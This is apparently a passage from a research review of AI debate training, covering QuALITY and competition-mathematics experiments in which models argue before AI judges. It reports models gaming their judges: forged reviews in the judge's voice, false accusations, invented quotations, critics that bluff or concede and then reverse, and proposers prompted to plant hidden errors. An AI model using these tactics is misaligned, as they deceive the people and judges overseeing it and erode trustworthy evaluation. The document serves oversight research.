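The researchers collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions and trained the model on them. They had the trained model debate to produce another 7,512 pairs, then went back to the imitation-only model and trained it on the combined set. They trained consultants the same way, but without an opponent. A debater learned from only two batches of its own debates, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would keep debating the latest version of itself.

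### What the judge gained

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation-only version. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher with two fully trained debaters than with two imitation-only ones. The debaters' training never used the correct answers, so it did not reward them for making the judge more accurate.

The gain is small, at about 17 questions. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but a gain this small could not produce that p-value from only 433 right-or-wrong verdicts for each model. The test presumably used more data on the same questions, such as repeated debates. If it treated those data as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result.

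Training made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with the imitation-only consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time. If the judge's accuracy stayed near the 68% average for consultancy, its acceptance of right answers rose from about 54% to 68%, and its acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 18% to 32%. Training would then have made the consultant more convincing by the same amount, about 14 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong.

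Arnesen and colleagues also tested the trained consultants in two formats that let the judge hear both sides. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
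| Double consultancy | The same four speeches, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | Four speeches by debaters who have read each other's openings | 77% |

Comparing single with ensembled consultancy shows the value of having evidence for both answers. Suppose a credulous judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and gives the wrong answer a 70% chance after hearing the consultant who argues for that one. Judging after each consultant alone, it is right once and wrong once. Averaging the two judgments gives the right answer (80 + 30) / 2, or 55%, so the judge now gets the question right, because its bias toward whichever consultant it hears largely cancels out.

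Double consultancy also lets the judge weigh one quotation directly against another. The last step, to debate, both lets the debaters reply to each other and changes how they were trained.

### Whether refutation mattered

To isolate the effect of training, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for single-turn debates. Neither side can reply in such a debate, so the judge reads exactly what it would read in a one-turn double consultancy, and any difference must come from the training.

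The debater and consultant models started out equal. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. One-turn debates led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates, so the debaters' replies added little. Debate's small lead over double consultancy therefore seems to come from what the debaters learned when the judge could compare them with an opponent.

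This result is awkward for the original theory, in which honesty is the better strategy because an opponent can expose lies. The rebuttals may have been poor, since Llama-3-8B often repeated itself or ran out of space mid-sentence, and the experiment cannot show whether the judge would have used better ones. The task may also matter, because a judge who has not read the story mostly lacks evidence, which opening speeches can supply. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, although a single critique of a visible answer often did help.

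The results by question difficulty suggest where debate training helped most. Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation-only debater which answer it would rather defend and called a question easy if it chose the correct one. It did so 66% of the time.

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
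| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate's lead over double consultancy comes almost entirely from the hard questions, which the debater itself would have answered wrongly. On these questions, the judge chose the right answer about two thirds of the time after reading the debater's arguments for both sides. This is encouraging for training, because a judge can only correct a model's answers if its verdicts are better than the model's own choices.

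### Quotations, repetition and false accusations

Arnesen and colleagues tracked how the models' methods changed, but did not measure manipulation directly. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-only version. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. The researchers suggest that an opponent makes unsupported claims look weak by comparison, which would discourage a debater from relying on them.

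They also gave the transcripts to an untrained GPT-4o judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned techniques that work on judges in general, while the consultants learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against. But the consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation even if the relationship is just as close. A technique that works on both judges may also be dishonest, especially when the judges are related models that may share weaknesses.

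The published transcripts, from a few randomly selected questions, make the debaters look less impressive. One question is whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The trained debater for the first answer quotes a rehearsed proposal that asks her to be "provisionally mine", which is strong evidence. The other debater pads its case with a long quotation about kicking a broken lift door, which shows that quoting more doesn't always mean giving more evidence.

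The debater with the better case also lies. In its opening speech it says twice that its opponent's quotation is not in the story, although its opponent has not yet spoken. In its second speech it makes the same accusation against a genuine quotation, then quotes the same sentence itself. A debater could make this accusation in support of either answer, whatever the story says, so it is manipulation even when the answer is right. The judge could have caught the second false accusation, because the tool had marked the quotation as genuine.

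One trained consultant also attributed a genuine quotation to the wrong speakers. In a story about a jealous official, a man accuses the official of having been interested in the man's girlfriend. The consultant attributed the line first to the official and then to the girlfriend, and used it as proof of the official's jealousy. The tool approved the quotation each time because it checks only the wording, not the speaker. Another trained consultant put its quotations in ordinary quotation marks, which the tool does not check. If the researchers counted only quotations marked for the tool to check, some of the 70% fall may reflect formatting rather than a loss of evidence.

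At a talk in October 2024, an audience member asked Julian Michael, one of the three researchers, whether rewarding good debaters would also make models manipulative. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, answered that this is a common worry and that training has to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments from a debater that breaks agreed rules of good faith. His own study did not test this second safeguard, and it offers little support for the first, since the debaters' replies had no measurable effect on the verdicts.

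### From better verdicts to better answers

Michael noted that the supervisor had become more accurate, but that the study could not meet the aim of training models to be more truthful themselves, because the debaters were assigned sides. He added that it is unclear how a debate between two wrong answers should push a model towards the right one.

The baseline was also easy to beat. Arnesen and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model in ordinary RLHF chooses its own answer, and even Llama-3-8B would have chosen correctly on 66% of these questions. The 9-point gap between debate and single consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how much debate would improve on normal training. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a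 side at random. On tasks with no hidden text, however, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

GPT-4 Turbo was an unusual kind of weak judge because it was far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter models it judged and lacked only the text of the story. A judge of research or complex code may have every document and still fail to follow the argument. Quotations would then help much less, and the judge would depend more on an opponent that can find the faulty step. Human debaters had also done better on QuALITY. According to Bowman, people judging debates between experienced human debaters were right 84% of the time, so the trained models probably failed to use some useful evidence.

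Kenton and colleagues changed most of this in their 2026 training runs. They let the proposer choose its own answer and measured whether that answer was correct. They also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, and consultancy with a lone-judge baseline.

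## Training on mathematics: debate against a lone judge and an answer key

In competition mathematics, a program can compare any final answer with a reference, so it is easy to see whether training has improved a model's answers or only made it more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They randomly split the problems in half, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other, the validation set.

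### Three rewards for one model

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen throughout training. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was grading a model better at mathematics than itself.

The researchers trained this policy in three set-ups: with a lone judge, with debate, and with an answer key.

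The lone judge had fairly strict instructions. Its prompt mentioned an absent opponent who would win if the answer was wrong, and told the judge to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them.

The first two set-ups used the answer key only to measure what the policy had learned. A developer with a key would train on it, so researchers withheld it from training to simulate tasks that lack one, but kept it for finding out what went wrong. The third set-up gives a rough upper limit on what the first two could achieve.

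### A higher peak

With the lone judge, accuracy rose, peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy climbed more slowly, reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The table gives the peaks on the validation set.

| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
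| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, meaning the distance between the lone judge's peak and the answer key's:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Most of the improvement came from training against a judge alone, which raised the policy's accuracy from below 66.7% to 72.6%, a gain of at least 6 points. Adding a critic for debate raised it by about 2 more points, or about 21 correct answers per thousand questions.

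The 45% figure is less certain than debate's higher peak, because it is one small difference divided by another. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. If instead the answer key's peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two were exact, the share would be 66%. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run. The training reward in that run began to fall about 40% of the way through, although validation accuracy had apparently levelled off by then.

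Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the lone judge's. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. Attempts at a hard question tend to all fail, so ten attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of ten questions.

### Why the plateau matters more

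The researchers found the peaks in the table by checking each run against the answer key and picking its best point afterwards. A developer without a key cannot do this. With the lone judge, such a developer could watch only the reward, which kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The developer would therefore have reason to continue training and would end up with a worse model than it had at an earlier step.

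Kenton and colleagues value the plateau more than the 2-point gain, because stopping training too late does little harm if accuracy stays near its peak. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the MCC) likewise fell steadily in the lone-judge runs but stayed stable for much longer under debate. The researchers suspect that this stability also explains the higher peak, since training can keep improving the model's mathematics for longer when the judge still recognises correct answers. They say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the verdicts stable, or why accuracy then stops short of the level reached with the answer key.

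Slower learning might explain part of the plateau. Debate used a lower learning rate and split batches, so the proposer had changed less at any given step than it would have with a lone judge. Kenton and colleagues do not report the obvious control, a lone-judge run at the lower rate.

They do have some evidence that the debaters had settled down instead of drifting slowly towards the same hacks. They paired each proposer with critics from 5% of the training steps earlier and later in the same run. Later proposers tended to win more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, after which the improvement became inconsistent. Critics stopped getting reliably better at about 25%. They also found no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

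The plateau also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, accuracy collapsed under debate too. The researchers could detect the collapse only because they had an answer key, so a developer working on an unlabelled task would have to guess a limit or reuse one from a task like mathematics. The limit did not have to be precise, though, since limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar peaks.

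### Forged reviews

In the lone-judge runs, the proposer began to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or of a critic, even though these runs had no critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all of them did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed, although its prompt said that all of them could be solved.

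In one published example, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in numerical order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many different typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters were still in the pile, giving 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But the secretary may have already typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. Adding the cases gives 704.

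After deriving 128, the proposer wrote a series of imaginary reviews in which the critic "can't find flaws", the judge follows every step, and the result is an "Easy win". The real judge then repeated the argument and accepted the answer. It put letter 9 at the end of the afternoon, while the proposer had put it at the start, and it missed the difference.

A forged review works as well for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it is manipulation in the sense used here. The idea probably came from the proposer's prompt. The only solution prompt that Kenton and colleagues print tells the proposer that an opponent called Bob will scrutinise its work and that a less capable judge will decide.

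The judge also checked less as training went on. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the proposer's steps. Since the judge's weights never changed, the cause must have been a change in how the proposer wrote.

Under debate, the researchers did not see the same hacking late in training, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. This may be because a forged concession does little to persuade the judge when a real objection comes directly after it. A developer might also have stopped the impersonation more simply by penalising any solution that mentions the judge or an opponent, but the policy could then have found another trick. The study did not test such a penalty.

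The proposer still took shortcuts under debate and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one example from 65% of the way through training, it had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach that limit, which it can't. Its answer was about 15.86 instead of the correct 15.97. The critic identified the mistake, and the judge rejected the answer.

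These observations are the study's main evidence that debate makes the deployed answers less manipulative. They are encouraging because the answers are the part of the debate that developers keep. But the observations come from a partly automated reading of transcripts. The size of the improvement is also unknown, because Kenton and colleagues give the rate of impersonation only for the lone-judge runs and did not count shortcuts or authoritative language in either set-up.

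### When the judge cannot work things out

The standard judge could reason at length and solve many of the problems itself. To test a judge that had to depend on the debaters, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. They then compared a lone judge, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which the proposer also wrote a rebuttal.

The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest when it judged alone, more slowly when it also saw a critique, and slowest when a rebuttal was added. Accuracy on the validation set was likewise lowest with the lone judge and highest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with one critique and the standard judge. Adding a rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge, presumably because that judge's verdicts were already holding up.

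Even with a rebuttal, the weakened judge started out less accurate than the standard judge, but its accuracy then fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with one critique. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This makes sense for training, because a judge that often errs but still favours correct answers pushes the policy weakly in the right direction, and enough steps can make up for the weakness. Once the policy learns to get more of its wrong answers accepted, further steps make things worse.

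In its rebuttals, the proposer used questionable tactics such as bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, and the proposer's first answers improved. Without a critic, the proposer again resorted to impersonation, with lines such as "The judge is convinced".

In a published debate with a rebuttal, the proposer had solved an equation correctly. The critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error, and the proposer replied that its calculation was standard and correct. The judge ruled for the proposer. Kenton and colleagues say the rebuttal enabled this verdict, but such a vague objection might have failed without the rebuttal.

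### Proposers told to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake in its visible solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy was very low at first, but training raised it to a peak close to the one the same set-up reached with the ordinary prompt. By late in training, the proposer simply solved the problems.

The lone judge achieved this too, so the recovery is not specific to debate. In both set-ups, the reward depended on convincing a judge that was trying to identify correct answers, and the researchers suggest that ignoring the prompt was easier than defending a planted error. Debate again reached a higher peak, and its verdicts stayed reliable for longer. When the weakened judge's critic was also instructed to mislead, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the peak stayed roughly the same.

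With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy took longer to start hacking when it was prompted to mislead than with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues think it spent about the first 20% of the steps learning to disregard that prompt. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

Some of this deception was clumsy in the early transcripts. One proposer wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", where the judge could read it. Another was looking for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its roots from the square root to the eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. It found no solution among the cases it tried, then announced that the answer was 1024.

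According to Kenton and colleagues, the judge spotted this gap and ruled against the proposer. But the judge's full evaluation shows that it first miscalculated the eighth root of 1024 as 1, and later asserted that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem (the correct answer is 4096). It rejected the solution only after recalculating and finding that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. Given these errors, it could easily have ruled for the proposer.

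Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test. A model prompted to deceive can stop as soon as the reward favours other behaviour. The study did not test a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training. That deception might be much harder to remove, particularly if the model could detect when a judge was scoring it.

### Why hacks carry over to new questions

A policy usually earns more reward on the questions it trained on than on new ones, because some of what it learned applies only to the training questions. This gap was large when training used the answer key and much smaller when it used an AI judge, with or without a critic.

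The smaller gap between training and validation reward partly reflects how well hacking generalises, so it is not the good sign it would normally be. Kenton and colleagues investigated this by repeating the experiment with a fifth of the training questions. With the answer key, reward on those questions rose faster than before, but reward on the validation set ended up lower. With the lone judge, the gap widened much less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a forged review can go at the end of any solution, but a trick for counting letters in a pile does not help with geometry.

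This means the policy could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere. It also means that the usual check for overfitting, measuring reward on questions kept out of training, would not reveal the problem. In the lone-judge runs, reward also rose on the validation questions, even as accuracy on them fell.

### Two other remedies

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to make the judge harder to fool without a critic. One was the pairwise comparison described earlier. The policy learned to hack it faster than it hacked a lone judge that made the same total number of judgments. Comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, and the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

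The other remedy required the proposer to write its solution as numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check short steps in order. Accuracy peaked lower than with an ordinary lone judge and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took up capacity the policy needed for mathematics. The limit may also have made the proposer leave out justifications that would have exposed a mistake, but the researchers did not study these transcripts in detail.

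The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also starts from numbered steps, but its critic picks out one step for the judge to check. Here the judge had to check every step without help. The poor result is therefore evidence against using short steps in place of a critic, but it doesn't show whether they would help alongside one.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic alongside the answers, because the frozen critics in their preliminary runs did no better than a lone judge, and sometimes worse. Freezing the critic would simplify debate training, let all of each batch train the answers, and prevent the critic from learning new ways to mislead the judge.

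By contrast, in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N pilot, an unoptimised critic helped about as much as an optimised one. The result was similar across several debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those the main debater sometimes got wrong. The pilot could still have missed a small benefit from optimising the critic.

The first difference between the two studies is how strongly the proposer was optimized to win. Best-of-N sampling raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points in the pilot, but reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly. It made forged reviews almost universal in the lone-judge runs. A policy trained against a frozen critic could likewise learn which mistakes that critic always misses and repeat them on every question.

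The critics may also have differed in how much of an advantage they had over their judges. Elasky and colleagues identified such an advantage as one of the conditions for debate to help. In the pilot, the critic was a stronger model than the judge, and the judge had to answer in one word, so the critic had plenty of room to help. In the mathematics runs, the policy initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge did. A frozen critic of about that ability might have had little to offer from the beginning. Kenton and colleagues say only that they used models available through an API, so it is hard to tell how capable their frozen critics were.

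Even a critic that starts with an advantage could lose it. As the proposer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a frozen critic may miss them even if it caught most of the early ones.

The critics' instructions could matter as well. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede that an answer was right. If the frozen critics in the mathematics runs had the "Honest Broker" prompt, they would have kept conceding, sometimes when the answer was wrong. In that case, a stricter prompt might have achieved part of what training did.

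Finally, the pilot could average an answer's score over many critiques, whereas in training each answer usually gets just one. An unoptimised critic might therefore be good enough on average but too erratic for a single critique to give a clear reward. This would slow learning more than misdirect it, because the noise averages out over many training steps, so it probably cannot explain the whole disagreement.

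*RLAC* (2025) trains a generator and a critic together on open-ended writing and coding tasks, but it differs from debate in how it rewards the critic. The critic has to name a specific test that the output will fail, and it earns its reward only if an external validator runs the test and the output fails. Because this critic gains nothing from bluffing, the method is a poor guide to whether training helps a critic whose reward depends on persuading a judge.

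To settle the dispute, researchers could run full training several times on the same problems, with the same judge, learning rate and word limit, and change only the critic. One group would use a critic that trains alongside the proposer, as before. The others would use frozen critics, all with instructions not to concede:

| Frozen critic | What it would mean if it did as well as the trained critic |
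|---|---|
| A copy of the policy before training | The critic needs no training |
| A copy of the critic from a finished debate run | The critic needs skill, but does not have to keep adapting |
| A more capable model | Ability matters more than practice at debating |

The second option looks promising because the critics in the mathematics runs stopped improving reliably after the first quarter of training. A lone-judge group at the same learning rate would show whether any of the critics helped.

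The runs would have to continue well past the lone-judge group's peak, since a frozen critic might look adequate until the proposer learns to beat it. If accuracy then fell, the researchers could show answers from late in training to a newly trained critic. If the new critic found errors that the frozen one had missed, the proposer would have learned to beat that particular critic, and Kenton and colleagues would be right that the critic has to keep learning.

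## When the critic learns to manipulate the judge

A critic that keeps learning can get better at finding errors or at bluffing, and it earns the same reward either way. In the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdicts stayed fairly reliable only when the length of critiques was limited. They contrast this with a smaller experiment from the same year, in which another team's proposer gave better answers while the judge's verdicts got much worse.

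### Better answers, worse verdicts

That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or a frozen copy of the Qwen model.

The researchers compared a lone judge, an answer key, and two forms of debate. The shorter debate had one solution and one critique. The longer one added a rebuttal by the proposer and then a closing statement by the critic, so the critic had the last word in both.

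The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate led to higher accuracy than the judge alone and lower accuracy than the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four set-ups were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already classify nearly all solutions correctly when training began.

This is weak evidence that debate improves answers. The plotted results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the lone judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had nearly mastered MATH before training, and suspect that this is why the team capped its private reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. That would apply to all four set-ups, though, so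 it doesn't explain their ranking.

But after about 50 steps of the longer debate, the accuracy of the Llama judge's verdicts fell sharply, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete and not good enough to count as a proof, which the researchers call a spurious-critique strategy. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to "back-stab". It first said that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared the solution incorrect in its closing statement. Each tactic works as well against right answers as against wrong ones, so both count as manipulation.

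The researchers blame the manipulation more on the rules of the game than on the models. Under those rules, the critic gained only from rejections, had no incentive to be honest, and spoke last. The researchers expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

### How the proposer can still learn

The proposer can improve without winning most of its debates, because training compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Its right answers only need to do better than its wrong ones. The table shows a hypothetical question that the proposer answers correctly 80% of the time.

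| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's verdicts that are correct | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic rarely bluffs | 90% | 30% | 86% | 60 points |
| Bluffs often work | 40% | 5% | 51% | 35 points |
| Bluffs nearly always work | 5% | 5% | 23% | None |

In the middle row, the judge is barely more accurate than chance and the proposer loses two thirds of its debates. But a right answer is still eight times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training favours right answers. The Qwen runs may have been in a similar state, since accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more of the correct solutions.

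*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the general rule for a common training algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation. With *a*, *f* and *p* as before, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is

gap = (a − f) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = p · a + (1 − p) · f

The numerator is Youden's J. When J is zero, the expected update is also zero, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers. The analysis assumes fixed error rates, but a critic changes them as it learns. In the Qwen runs, the algorithm subtracted the mean without dividing, so the gap was roughly *a* − *f*.

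A judge can also become so harsh that its verdicts provide little training signal. Suppose it accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Right answers are still ten times as likely to be accepted. But if the proposer is right 80% of the time and each answer in a group of eight gets a single vote, the judge will reject all eight in about half of the groups. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out, a group in which every answer has the same reward gives no gradient. Averaging several votes per answer makes such ties less common.

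### Tactics in the larger runs

The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned similar habits. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments.

With limits in place, critics pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but they also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At 150 words they became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critics that wrote in capitals, claimed to have found a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

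The standard judge could resist some of this manipulation. One problem asks when log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. It also considered *x* = 1, which makes the first term zero, and ruled it out. The critic called this reasoning contradictory and "the single, outcome-changing error". The judge checked *x* = 1 itself, found that it gives 0, 1 and 2/3, which don't form a geometric sequence, and accepted the solution.

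The critic took that phrase from its prompt and also used it in the valid critique of the minimisation problem described earlier, so the judge could not have told the two critiques apart by their tone. A more skilful critic might have won with a better quibble, that *x* = 1/4 gives −2, 0 and 0, which some definitions do not count as a geometric sequence.

The weakened judge could not reason at length and was easily swayed. The critic mostly bluffed against it, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. The critic's valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes.

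Training overrode the "Honest Broker" prompt, as described earlier, but it did not override a prompt telling the critic to deceive the weakened judge. That critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, whereas proposers told to deceive ended up solving the problems properly. This is probably because a proposer can win by giving a correct answer, but a critic has to be dishonest to win against one.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

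Kenton and colleagues also tested whether critics could do better with a different reward. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key in one of two ways:

- **Classifying:** the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether the solution was right.
- **Convincing:** the critic earned reward when the frozen judge reached the true verdict, which meant defending right solutions and attacking wrong ones.

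The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. They did not study the transcripts, so the cause is unclear.

This casts doubt on the idea that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. A critic rewarded for rejections soon found tactics that worked, while a critic rewarded for correct verdicts struggled even with the answer key to guide it. However, the second critic had a harder task, because it also had to learn when to support the proposer, and the two critics' scores are not directly comparable.

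### Whether the bluffing matters

Kenton and colleagues treat the critic as an advocate whose turns are disposable. On this view, a dishonest critique does no harm if the proposer's answers improve. The Qwen runs offer some support, since accuracy rose despite the spurious critiques. The runs in which the critic was told to deceive also offer some support, since the proposer's peak accuracy stayed roughly unchanged.

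The opposing view is that bluffing wears away the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Nothing in the critic's reward makes it stop while that difference is still large enough to learn from. In fact, the temptation grows as the proposer improves. The critic's average reward is

1 − p · a − (1 − p) · f

When the proposer is right half the time, the critic gains as much from getting right answers rejected as from getting wrong ones rejected. When the proposer is right 80% of the time, a small drop in the judge's acceptance rate for right answers is worth four times as much to the critic as an equal drop for wrong answers. So as training makes the proposer more accurate, the critic has more reason to attack correct answers.

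The judge may also respond by trusting critics less, but it would then miss real errors and start accepting wrong answers again. If it keeps trusting them, the answers it accepts may be the ones that best withstand critics' bluffs, for example because they sound more confident, and the proposer would learn to write that way.

The preliminary runs without word limits support the second view, because the proposer's accuracy collapsed even though the critic's turns were just as disposable. Kenton and colleagues do not explain the collapse in detail. If the judge had rejected every answer, the proposer would only have stopped learning, not become less accurate. Right answers may have lost their advantage altogether, or noisy updates may have damaged the model.

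So a bluffing critic is tolerable as long as right answers keep a clear advantage, and the two experiments differ in how well they protected that advantage. Kenton and colleagues used a judge that could solve two thirds of the problems alone, and they limited critiques to 150 words. The Llama judge was weaker, and the limit on critiques was 768 tokens, or perhaps 550 words. Too much else differed between the experiments to say whether the judge's ability or the length of the critiques mattered more.

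Mathematics is also a favourable case because a judge can often work out who is right. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in subjective tasks, which have no definite answer.

### What the deployed model may keep

When the proposer and the critic share weights, as they did in the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the deployed model has also been rewarded for making false accusations and, when the judge was weakened, for inventing quotations. Neither study measured whether these behaviors carry over to other tasks.

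Kenton and colleagues argue that if training often rewards a model for getting around what its user wanted, the model may come to act as though the ends justify the means. They hope debate will prevent this by catching such behaviour in the proposer. But a critic that wins by lying may learn the same lesson, and debate gives it thousands of opportunities to lie.

There is also reason to expect less carry-over, because the two roles have different prompts and the model could learn to bluff only when prompted to act as a critic. The proposer's late solutions under debate contained none of the forged reviews that appeared with the lone judge, which suggests that the critic's habits had not taken over the proposer's role. This is limited reassurance, because the solutions were all to the kind of mathematics problem the model had trained on.

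The habits seem most likely to reappear in work that resembles the critic's role, such as reviewing a colleague's code or refereeing a paper. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model a set of correct solutions, asking for an honest review, and counting the errors it invents. They would need to run the same test on the original model, and on one trained by a lone judge because that training also teaches manipulation.

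Separate weights for each role would let developers discard the critic along with its critiques. Guan and Hou kept separate copies, but their players learned too little to show whether this helps. Separate weights would not protect the judge, since the critic would still have the same incentive to bluff.

### Possible remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to restrain the critic, but have tried only some of them in debate training:

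| Remedy | Tried in debate training? |
|---|---|
| Word limits | Yes. Verdicts stayed reliable with the standard judge. |
| Penalties for spurious critiques | No, but researchers have used similar checks to train models that grade proofs. |
| Simultaneous final statements | Partly. One study used simultaneous turns, with assigned sides. |
| A critic free to agree | Partly. Preliminary runs that allowed draws showed no benefit. |
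| Stronger judges | Yes. Bluffing developed more slowly but did not stop. |

Kenton and colleagues stated a word limit in the prompt and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. This is easy to do, but it makes the critic less effective without making it more honest. Fifty words may be enough to point out a wrong sign but too few to explain a subtle gap in a proof. A limit can therefore keep the critic from explaining the errors that the judge most needs help with, and this problem should get worse on longer and harder tasks.

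**Penalties for spurious critiques.** The write-up of the Qwen runs suggests a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Work on grading proofs has met a similar problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to give proofs the same scores as experts did, but the model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. The researchers then trained a second model to check that the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and added its feedback to the grader's training. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a reward that compares a grader's claimed errors with expert annotations and takes false positives into account.

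Both methods use expert judgments, which debate is supposed to make less necessary. Without them, it is unclear who should decide whether a critique is spurious, because the proposer has an incentive to call every critique spurious and the critic has been fooling the judge.

A penalty also discourages honest suspicion. Suppose a valid objection earns 1, a spurious one costs 3, and silence earns nothing. If *s* is the critic's confidence that its objection is valid, speaking up pays only when

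s − 3(1 − s) > 0

which means that *s* must exceed 75%. A critic that is 60% sure it has found an error would say nothing, although the judge would want to hear about it.

If both debaters write their final statements at the same time, neither can tailor its statement to the other's. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way but did not compare it with taking turns, so their study cannot show whether simultaneous statements reduce bluffing.

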